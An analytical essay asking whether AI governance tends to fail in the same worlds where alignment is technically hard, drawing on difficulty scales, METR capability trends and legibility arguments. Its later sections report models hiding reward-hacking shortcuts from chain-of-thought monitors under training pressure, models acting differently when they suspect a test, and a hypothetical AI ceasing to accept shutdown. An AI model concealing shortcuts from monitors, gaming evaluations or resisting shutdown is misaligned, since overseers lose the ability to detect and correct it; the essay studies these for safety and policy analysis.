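# Does governance fail in the same scenarios where AI alignment is technically hard?

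## What would it mean for governance and alignment to fail in the same scenarios?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI governance is how governments, companies and international bodies control the way people build and use these systems. People who expect advanced AI to go well often count both on researchers to learn how to align very capable systems and on governments and companies to hold dangerous systems back if the researchers are too slow.

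A backup is worth little if it fails whenever the thing it backs up fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with technical safeguards. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with only one technique.

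Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, describes how the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

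Governance might fail in the same scenarios where alignment is technically hard. To tell whether it does, we need a way to sort possible futures by how hard alignment is, and a standard for judging whether governance failed in each one.

### A scale of difficulty

The technical difficulty of alignment is the amount of research, testing and time it would take to align very capable AI systems, whether or not anyone knows that amount. A hard world is a possible future in which that amount is very large, and an easy world is one in which it is small.

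Nobody knows how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described a spectrum of difficulty that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo moon programme, to somewhere near the far end, where alignment resembles P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the Apollo level was still very possible. The misaligned models that researchers had caught by then were easy to catch, often because they wrote out their bad reasoning. Success with those models was therefore weak evidence about systems too clever for people to check.

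Sammy Martin turned Olah's spectrum into a ten-point scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level is defined by the least demanding technique that would suffice to align AI powerful enough to transform the world. The table groups the levels into three bands, as in the 2024 sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, and adds the response that the two articles recommend for each band.

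| Levels | What would be enough to align very capable AI | Response required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Ordinary training with no special precautions (1); careful training on human feedback (2); added feedback from an AI that follows written principles (3) | Routine regulation, testing and incident reporting, as in software security |
| 4–7 | Other AI systems that help people supervise (4); AI that also researches better supervision (5); tools that inspect a model's internal workings (6); experiments on dangerous but contained systems (7) | Enough time for the leading projects to develop these methods and use them |
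| 8–10 | New theory, worked out before the systems exist (8); an alternative to today's neural networks (9); nothing (10) | Proof that the problem is this hard, and then a halt to development |

The levels only rank difficulty. Level 8 is not twice as hard as level 4, and Martin suspects the jumps are especially big between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

The scale is also meant to exclude politics. Martin notes that it measures technical alignment, not everything needed to survive advanced AI. If "hard" included reckless companies and weak regulators, hard worlds would be badly governed by definition, and there would be no link between difficulty and governance to investigate.

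The separation isn't perfect, though. In both articles, a technique is good enough if it can align an AI capable of reducing the overall danger from misaligned systems, for example by strengthening cyberdefence. Where governments already restrain reckless developers, there is less danger left to reduce, so a weaker AI is enough. Alignment can therefore be rated as harder in a badly governed world even when the technical facts are the same. Comparing only the work needed to align systems at a fixed level of capability avoids this problem.

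### Falling short of what is required

Governance fails when the response by governments, companies or international bodies falls short of what the actual technical difficulty requires, so whether a given response fails depends on that difficulty. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguishes a "problem profile", the technical facts fixed by nature, from a "competence profile", the range of problem profiles on which a civilisation would avoid disaster. Competence includes progress on safety techniques, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back when it is too dangerous. Governance has to supply much of the last two.

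If governance is judged by whether it gives alignment work enough time, a strong response can fail in a hard world while a weaker one succeeds in an easy world. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) grades responses by how much time they would provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, action by the US government one to three years, and a single company using up its lead over its rivals two to nine months. Suppose that in an easy world alignment needs six more months of work, and the leading company uses an eight-month lead to do it. Governance succeeds without any government action. In a hard world, the work needs eight years, and an alarmed US government steps in and secures three. Governance fails, even though the response is far stronger by any ordinary measure.

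A count of laws passed or models delayed cannot settle whether governance does better or worse in worlds where alignment is hard. The count has to be compared with how much governance those worlds require, which nobody knows.

### A worked example

Suppose that alignment is technically hard in half of all possible worlds and that governance fails in half of all worlds. These invented figures don't determine how often both problems occur in the same world. The share of worlds with both problems is the share where alignment is hard multiplied by the rate at which governance fails in those worlds.

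| Relation between difficulty and governance | Failure rate in hard worlds | Failure rate in easy worlds | Failure rate in all worlds | Share of worlds both hard and badly governed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Difficulty goes with failure | 80% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Difficulty mobilises people | 20% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

The overall failure rate is the same in every row, so someone who knew exactly how often governance fails and how often alignment is hard could still be wrong by a factor of four about how often both happen together.

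The last column does not give the probability of catastrophe. A world where alignment is hard and governance is bad might still avoid catastrophe by luck, and things can go wrong even where alignment is easy, since a company that knows how to align its system may skip the work to beat a rival. Hubinger allows that people could fail even in the steam-engine case, and calls this a particularly embarrassing way to fail.

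Independence is also harder to achieve than the first row suggests, because harder problems require stronger governance. Suppose each world has two scores from 0 to 100, one for the strength of response it requires and one for the strength of response it gets, and that the scores are independent and uniformly distributed. Governance fails when the response scores below the requirement, which happens in half of all worlds, as in the table. But hard worlds, those with requirements above 50, have an average requirement of 75, so the response falls short in 75% of them, compared with 25% of easy worlds. As a result, 37.5% of all worlds are both hard and badly governed, which is nearly as bad as the second row, even though responses in this example are no weaker in hard worlds than in easy ones.

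This favors the pessimistic answer from the start, though less so if responses vary much more from world to world than requirements do. Even getting down to 25% requires governments to respond more strongly when alignment is harder, and getting down to 10% requires them to respond a great deal more strongly.

### Direct causes and common causes

Two quite different mechanisms could make the failures coincide.

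Technical difficulty might weaken governance. A harder problem may leave institutions less time, make its dangers harder for them to see, or make caution so burdensome that rivals race. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the sequel to the difficulty scale, describes one such path, in which checking whether a system is aligned takes far more effort at higher levels of difficulty. At the low levels, a good score on a truthfulness test is decent evidence of alignment. At the high levels, even realistic trial deployments and probes of the model's internals can wrongly suggest that a system is safe, and a company may release an unsafe system because it passed every test.

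Dung and Mai's work suggests another way governance and alignment could fail together. In an analysis they call exploratory, they compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that burden developers least shared almost all their weaknesses, while the two with the fewest weaknesses would carry a high "safety tax", meaning that the resulting systems would be less capable or much more expensive to train. If that is right, the less burdensome techniques would tend to fail together in scenarios where alignment is hard. Safety would then become a political problem, because it would depend on someone's willingness to accept the high safety tax, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will do so when they fear falling behind.

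The other mechanism is a common cause. A civilisation with poor institutions may do poor alignment research and also write poor laws, without either failure causing the other. The best-known statement of this idea comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long pessimistic about advanced AI. Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that success requires clearing technical, sociopolitical and moral hurdles. Elsewhere that year, Soares listed these hurdles at length, writing that a leading organisation must have enough time and that governments must not flail in ways that block a solution. Soares added that researchers must see each lethal problem early enough to solve it, and that managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under intense pressure.

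One objection to such a list is that the low odds of clearing each hurdle should not be multiplied together, because the hurdles are probably correlated. Soares agreed that they are, especially through humanity's general competence, since the ability to solve one of these problems is evidence of the ability to solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and adding hurdles to the list cannot push it below the chance that Soares is wrong about how competent humanity will be. This did little to reassure Soares, who rated humanity's present competence very low and cited the American response to COVID-19 as evidence.

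People sometimes read this as an argument that governance fails where alignment is hard. It is an argument that governance fails where alignment goes *unsolved*. The same author denied that pessimism about alignment has to rest on extraordinary technical difficulty. Soares called alignment "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", of a kind humanity has managed many times, and located the trouble in the fact that almost nobody was working on the hard parts. (A normal scientific problem can still rank high on the difficulty scale. Martin builds levels 8 and above on Soares's own prediction that AI systems will at some point leap in ability and shake off whatever alignment they had.)

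Bad governance can be perfectly correlated with unsolved alignment and still be independent of how hard alignment is. Suppose half of all civilisations are competent, regardless of how hard alignment is for them. The competent ones always solve alignment and govern well, and the incompetent ones never do either. Unsolved alignment and bad governance then always occur together. But governance fails in half of hard worlds and half of easy ones. If half of all worlds are hard, 25% are both hard and badly governed, which is the share expected under independence.

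The difference affects what counts as evidence. If competence is the only link, news that alignment is harder than people thought is not evidence about how well governments will behave, but their record on pandemics or financial crises is strong evidence. If difficulty itself weakens governance, the same news is also a reason to expect worse governance, and a good record on slow, visible problems is not very reassuring.

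Both mechanisms may operate at once, and governance can also affect how hard alignment is. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* points out that some designs may be much easier to align than others of equal ability. An industry under weak rules may pick the design that is quickest to build, and so make alignment harder.

### Two hypotheses

A common cause alone need not connect governance to the technical difficulty of alignment, so the remaining question is which of two hypotheses about direct causes is right.

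The compounding hypothesis holds that governance is more likely to fall short when alignment is harder. It predicts that harder problems come with less warning, that regulators find the most dangerous flaws hardest to recognise, and that rivals cut more corners as safety becomes more expensive. If the hypothesis is right, past technologies with harder safety problems should have had worse governance relative to their needs, and serious AI incidents should bring responses that are real but too small or too late.

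The mobilisation hypothesis holds that hard alignment problems frighten people into acting. Such problems should produce early, visible failures, which should lead to binding rules and slower releases, and rivals should cooperate more as the shared danger grows. A less often noticed prediction is that governance should do worst when alignment is easy, because nothing alarming happens until a careless developer gets an easy problem wrong.

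A lot of evidence will fit both hypotheses. The mobilisation hypothesis predicts new laws after a frightening incident, but the compounding hypothesis also allows for them, as long as the required response grows faster than the actual one. The hypotheses differ on whether the gap between the required and actual response narrows or widens as the problem gets harder.

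## Does a harder alignment problem leave institutions less time?

The time institutions have to react runs from the first convincing sign of danger until the damage becomes irreversible. Even if this period were always the same length, governance would fail more often in worlds where alignment is hard, because institutions there need more time. The stronger claim is that they also have less time, because the difficulty itself delays the warning or brings the danger forward.

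### How difficulty could delay the warning

If a flaw shows up in weak systems, developers can find it while it is easy to fix and have several generations of models to practise on, and regulators have those same generations in which to write rules. But a flaw might appear only in a system capable enough to notice when people are testing it, so that tests on weaker systems would not detect it. Researchers would then be unable to practise on weaker systems, which would make the flaw harder to fix, and regulators would have less warning.

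Soares gave an extreme version of this argument in 2022, predicting that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise to fields such as physics and bioengineering in which it had no specific training, but that its alignment will not. In Soares's view, many different training tasks reward the same lessons about accurate thinking, and those lessons hold in every field, as arithmetic does, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers wanted. Soares compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it did so through hunger and sexual desire. Once humans could reason abstractly, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

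Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept being shut down and answer moral questions. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly increase, and the training that made it accept shutdown stops working. Regulators in this scenario would see their most reassuring test results just before the danger. Soares concedes that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, since they would see little further evidence beforehand.

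Critics reply that somebody, perhaps a government, will have a slightly weaker AI first, and that this will keep any single system from taking control of the future. Soares answers that humans made a sudden leap past other animals on measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. The critics say that natural selection was not a very intelligent designer, or that humans got their edge from culture, which already exists for AI to use. Soares left the exchange at that point. Human evolution is a single case with no engineers watching, so it is weak evidence that AI companies will see a similar leap. If they do, though, alignment will almost automatically be both hard and short on time, because the sudden leap is what makes it hard. That would apply only near the top of Martin's ten-point scale. At levels 4 to 7, researchers can study many of the failures in systems they already have, and the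 difficulty is mostly the amount of work left to do.

AI that automates AI research could shorten the time between the first serious warning and the danger, even if abilities rise smoothly. Suppose some measure of capability doubles six times in that period. Institutions would have three and a half years if each doubling took seven months, but less than two years if each took 3.6 months.

Faster progress reduces the time institutions have equally whether alignment is easy or hard, unless automation helps capabilities research more than alignment research, which it may well do. The research group Epoch AI found recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models do worse where checking takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models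 designed new AI evaluations for the staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The staff considered none of them useful. Hard alignment work is probably more like designing evaluations than solving equations, since much of Hubinger's worry is that people will be unable to check what very clever systems do. If so, the harder alignment work is to check, the further automated research will advance capabilities ahead of it. This inference rests on a handful of tasks, but it gives a reason to expect that harder alignment leaves institutions less time in the middle of the difficulty scale too, even without a sudden leap in capabilities.

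### Why the link might not hold

The difficulty of alignment depends on how training shapes a system's goals, while the speed of AI progress depends on chips, data, money and ideas for better algorithms, so a harder alignment problem doesn't necessarily leave less time. If chips became scarce or the ideas ran out, there could be decades to work on even a very hard alignment problem.

A harder alignment problem might even slow AI development. Few businesses would let an AI run their payroll if it ignored instructions one time in fifty. Developers who cannot make their systems trustworthy may have to delay releases, and may sell less and so have less to spend on the next model. On this view, dangerous AI arrives later if alignment is harder.

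That brake works only if somebody notices the misbehaviour, and a system that behaves well until it is powerful will still sell. Releasing a system late also doesn't delay the danger much if the developer uses it in-house. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from models it had not released.

### What METR measured

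METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

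For METR's other November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

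METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. It adds that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

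Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore has to take METR's word for the number. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. METR took no payment for the work, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that groups like METR get access only at the companies' discretion.

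Measurement also takes time. The 11 weeks at Anthropic amount to about 70% of a doubling. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, so the public learned of a possible early warning 113 days late, or slightly more than one doubling.

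### Eighteen months in doublings

Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of tasks that models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold rise. Models that could do 27-hour tasks when the bill became law could do tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, when its main rules began to apply. This doesn't include the time Congress needs to pass the bill.

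The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) published several estimates of it in January, covering different periods, and the table gives the result for each, using the same arithmetic.

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Rise in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| Since 2023, January estimate | 131 days | 4.2 | 18-fold |
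| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 5 | 32-fold |
| Since 2024, January estimate | 89 days | 6.2 | 71-fold |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10%, the 32-fold rise would be between 23-fold and 47-fold.

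A task that takes 32 times as long is not 32 times as hard, and certainly not 32 times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Benchmarks also overstate what the models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing.

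OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports the first half of that argument better than the second. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of OpenAI's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts their horizon nearer 3 hours than 27. But in March they had completed only 23% of those tasks, and by October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam's view of AI's progress is gloomier because it is based on the tasks agents complete 80% of the time. If agents' horizon on real work is an eighth of their horizon on benchmarks but grows at the same rate, institutions have about 11 extra months, the time the horizon takes to double three times.

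Whether that is enough depends on how close the danger is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, fears an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, an 18-month delay would make the bill useless. According to Mother Jones, most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away, which would leave time for a law that passed soon.

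### The Collingridge dilemma

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this mismatch in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He judged that even the policymakers who had begun to act were at least a year behind. Time horizons double more than three times in a year, which is a tenfold rise.

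Amodei draws on the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not push for binding rules sooner, despite the danger of delay. Early on, people cannot foresee a technology's effects, and by the time they can, the technology is hard to change. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Amodei feared that a law written then would impose pointless work and miss the worst risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. So in 2025 it supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use the evidence to write narrower rules.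 By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, and he called for mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in light rules, but its reasoning is sound for some levels of difficulty. Waiting for evidence does little harm if failures appear early and developers can correct them, but much more in the scenario Soares describes, where the evidence collected in the meantime is falsely reassuring. An early law would also be most likely to regulate the wrong thing in that scenario. Waiting and legislating early both become riskier as alignment gets harder, which favours the compounding hypothesis.

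The dilemma also recurs at each new stage. Amodei expects that AI may need much stricter controls, perhaps fairly soon, comparable to those on nuclear materials, but he advises against adopting them before the evidence supports them. Following the same advice delayed the testing rules by two years, and more than six doublings now occur in that time.

### Which institutions can act within one doubling?

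Congress is slow, but other institutions can move much faster. A president can sign an executive order in a day, and federal agencies can begin to carry it out within weeks. In well under 3.6 months, such an order can set up voluntary testing or change what the government buys. It cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, and the next president can cancel it. Amodei welcomed the Trump administration's order on AI, but only as an incremental step.

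Regulators act quickly when they already have the power they need. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI regulation, can ground an aircraft type within days of a crash because Congress gave it that authority in advance. Consumer protection agencies can likewise demand documents from an AI company within one doubling, although a court case may take years. But no equivalent agency for AI has standing power to take a model out of use, which is why Amodei wants Congress to create one. Legislators can't pass a law within 3.6 months of a warning, but a regulator could act in that time if a law passed before the warning gave it the power.

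Companies can act fastest of all, since an executive can stop a training run the same day. They also have time for slower changes. OpenAI's effort on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with much of the growth coming after a security incident in July. But a company can reverse its own decisions just as fast. In September, Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. In October, METR still found Anthropic's models improving at twice the old rate.

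Actions that can be taken quickly tend to gain little time. Greenblatt estimates that a company acting alone gains months and the US government gains years, so a hard alignment problem usually requires action by the slower institutions.

However, a fast measure could hold development back while a slower one takes effect. If developers agreed to slow down enough to stretch the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months, time horizons would double two and a half times instead of five during the 18-month wait for the SAFE AI Act, rising less than sixfold instead of 32-fold. For now, only developers could impose that pace within one doubling, but a regulator could too if Congress gave it the power in advance.

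## Can institutions act on a danger they cannot see or measure?

A regulator that can take a model out of use within days still needs a reason to do so. Usually the reason will be something that people outside the research field can recognise, such as a failed test or a break-in. If a safety problem produces no such sign, even a fast and powerful institution has nothing to act on.

### Wei Dai's argument

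The computer engineer Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, sorted safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. They find legible problems obvious or can follow an explanation of them. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

Wei Dai assumed that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system, or let others deploy it, while a problem they understand (a "legible" problem) looks unsolved. If only illegible problems remain, leaders will probably go ahead because they know of no reason to wait. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may even make one more likely, much as work on more capable AI does.

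Suppose leaders deploy as soon as every problem they can see looks solved. A legible problem, which they can see, needs four more years of work, and an illegible one, which they can't, needs six. They deploy after four years, when the illegible problem still needs two more years of work. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in three years, leaders deploy a year earlier, when the illegible problem still needs three. But if someone makes the leaders understand the illegible problem, they wait six years and deploy with both solved.

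This is why Wei Dai considered making a problem legible almost as good as solving it. Making a problem legible may also achieve more than working directly on an obscure one, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

Readers asked for examples of legible and illegible problems. A model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request is a legible problem, and AI companies will not knowingly release one. Wei Dai was reluctant to name illegible problems, expecting most readers to dismiss them as unreal, but listed many a few days later in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). They include the possibilities that AI might give people so much power that it corrupts their values, or might manipulate people without anyone intending it. Wei Dai admitted to feeling some hopelessness about ever making the whole list legible to the people who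 matter.

Many of the problems on the list are not alignment problems in the narrow sense. For example, an AI could do exactly what its users intend and still corrupt them. So even if Wei Dai is right about how leaders behave, it doesn't follow that alignment gets less legible as it gets harder.

### Do leaders stop when they can see a problem?

One reader called Wei Dai's premise the "halt assumption" and doubted it, since the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another reader expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if they could see a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Someone else thought that leaders already understand alignment well enough, but ignore it because the one reliable precaution, not building the system yet, would mean giving up too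 much.

If they are right, the worked example has a different result. Suppose leaders will deploy the system after three years, no matter which problems remain unsolved. Solving the legible problem by then doesn't bring deployment forward, and the system has one fewer flaw when it is released.

Wei Dai replied that the argument still works if it is about safety problems "that are actually likely to gate deployment" instead of legible ones. The logic of this version is sound, but if hardly any problem would make leaders wait, the warning applies to almost nobody, because little safety work would bring deployment forward.

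Companies have so far acted somewhere between these positions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Few safety problems are easier to see and understand than this one, and the companies responded by adding safeguards and releasing the models.

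Poor visibility can link technical difficulty to governance failure only if leaders would have stopped had they known about the problem. Leaders who ignore every warning fail when alignment is hard, whether or not the problem is visible. Visibility therefore matters more when leaders are more responsible.

### Legible to whom?

Wei Dai had conceded from the start that legibility is a spectrum, and had divided problems into legible and illegible only to keep the explanation simple. One reader thought the simplification mattered. If a problem becomes legible gradually, working on it while it is half understood may help others understand it, because a partial solution or a striking experiment gives them something to examine. When a reader suggested joining Anthropic to make obscure problems legible to its staff, Wei Dai called this a good point, but also warned that the value of working on a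 problem can turn negative once leaders understand it, if other problems remain obscure, and that researchers should then move on instead of continuing out of habit.

Legibility also depends on the audience. A reader argued that people who study catastrophic risk already understand enough to conclude that nobody should build very capable AI yet, and that the remaining task is to persuade the public and the powerful. Wei Dai agreed that some people were doing this, but thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, was relying too heavily on a single danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody found a way to align AI, policymakers would see no further reason for restraint, even though the other problems would still be unsolved.

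The sharpest critic suggested that the legible problems may be the important ones, in which case, if leaders do not halt anyway, Wei Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work and into fruitless contemplation. The critic suspected that people had neglected many obscure problems for good reason. Wei Dai pointed to a list of open philosophical problems, and to a philosopher who thought them important but found little appetite for them among AI researchers. The critic answered that most of them could wait until people had built a very capable AI that allowed them to correct it. Wei Dai referred the critic to an earlier argument that morality is itself unsolved and that human moral beliefs often come from competition for status. The exchange shows that neglected problems can be important, but it gives outsiders no way to tell which ones are.

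Another objection counts against Wei Dai's advice but supports the compounding hypothesis. A reader argued that the best time to work on a danger is when it is most legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in experiments and test remedies. If legible problems are therefore easier to solve, the problems that leaders cannot see will tend to be the harder ones.

### Are harder problems harder to see?

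A commenter on Wei Dai's essay proposed that a problem may be illegible because it affects only future systems, takes a long chain of unfamiliar ideas to explain, requires noticing that a common assumption about existing systems is wrong, or is emotionally or politically inconvenient. The first two reasons also make a problem technically harder, because researchers cannot experiment on a failure that does not happen yet, and few people can work on a problem that takes years to understand. Inconvenience has little to do with technical difficulty, since an easy problem can embarrass a company as much as a hard one.

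Some hard problems are easy to see, though. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and researchers keep devising new ones that defeat the defences. Anyone can understand these failures, and one reader suggested that a run of them could strengthen the case for a more cautious policy.

Problems can also become visible as AI improves. One reader thought this was the real point of disagreement between Wei Dai and researchers who work on current models, many of whom expect the dangers to become more apparent to everyone as systems grow more capable. Some evidence supports this expectation. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the previous year, when some models began to show early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their own situation.

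Difficulty alone does not hide a problem. When the people working on a hard problem get reliable feedback, they can see each failure, and the failures form a long public record. Without that feedback, they may not know that they have failed.

### How a measure can improve while the problem gets worse

Feedback can also become unreliable without anyone intending it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search that text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. The table restates them with the starting level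 of the first two measures set at 100.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk of shortcuts in the written reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by 61%, but signs of them in the solutions rose by 26%. If actual shortcuts increased at the same rate as those signs, the number of undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled, because both the total and the share that went undisclosed grew.

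A model can lower a penalty on reasoning that mentions shortcuts by no longer taking them or by taking them without mentioning them, and training reinforces either behavior. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in that second run, which is evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first.

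For any safety measure, the number of problems detected is the actual number multiplied by the share that gets detected. If a system has 100 flaws and its developer detects 90% of them, the developer reports 90. If the number of flaws doubles to 200 and the share detected falls to 30%, the developer reports 60. To a regulator who sees only the reports, the number of flaws would appear to have fallen by a third.

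One small run can't show how common this effect is, and a developer who knows about it can avoid causing it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google as saying it avoids training directly against its monitors and as urging the rest of the industry to keep model reasoning transparent.

Google could see the discrepancy only because it could also count shortcuts by looking at the solutions. That is often possible for a programming task. When the work is too difficult for people to check, as Hubinger fears it will be with very capable systems, the written reasoning may be the only evidence left, and nobody would find out if it stopped being reliable. This is a more concrete reason to think that harder problems are less visible than any I find in Wei Dai's discussion.

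Tests before release are losing value too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts of its Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic found signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a real choice. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that an earlier model often reasoned that real people were part of a simulation.

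For a regulator, this weakens good results much more than bad ones. Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and safe models always pass the test. If the test catches 80% of unsafe models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 5%. If unsafe models behave well when they suspect a test, and the test catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%. In both cases, a fail shows that the model is unsafe. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. But the regulator doesn't know which kind of test it has. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, suspicion of a test changes the model's behaviour.

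### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but they may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The Collingridge dilemma is similar, but it assumes that people come to understand a technology over time, which may not hold when problems are hidden. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder since their previous report in January 2025, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. A government that waited for better tests during that year would have had less reliable ones by the end of it.

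Yet Bengio also sees the evidence of danger growing, and told Transformer that this makes an agreement between nations more likely. The two observations are compatible because evidence that AI systems can deceive or cheat has become stronger, while evidence about whether a particular new system is safe has become weaker. Waiting may therefore help legislators decide whether to regulate AI at all, which depends mostly on the first kind of evidence, but it may not help a regulator decide whether to approve one model, which depends on the second.

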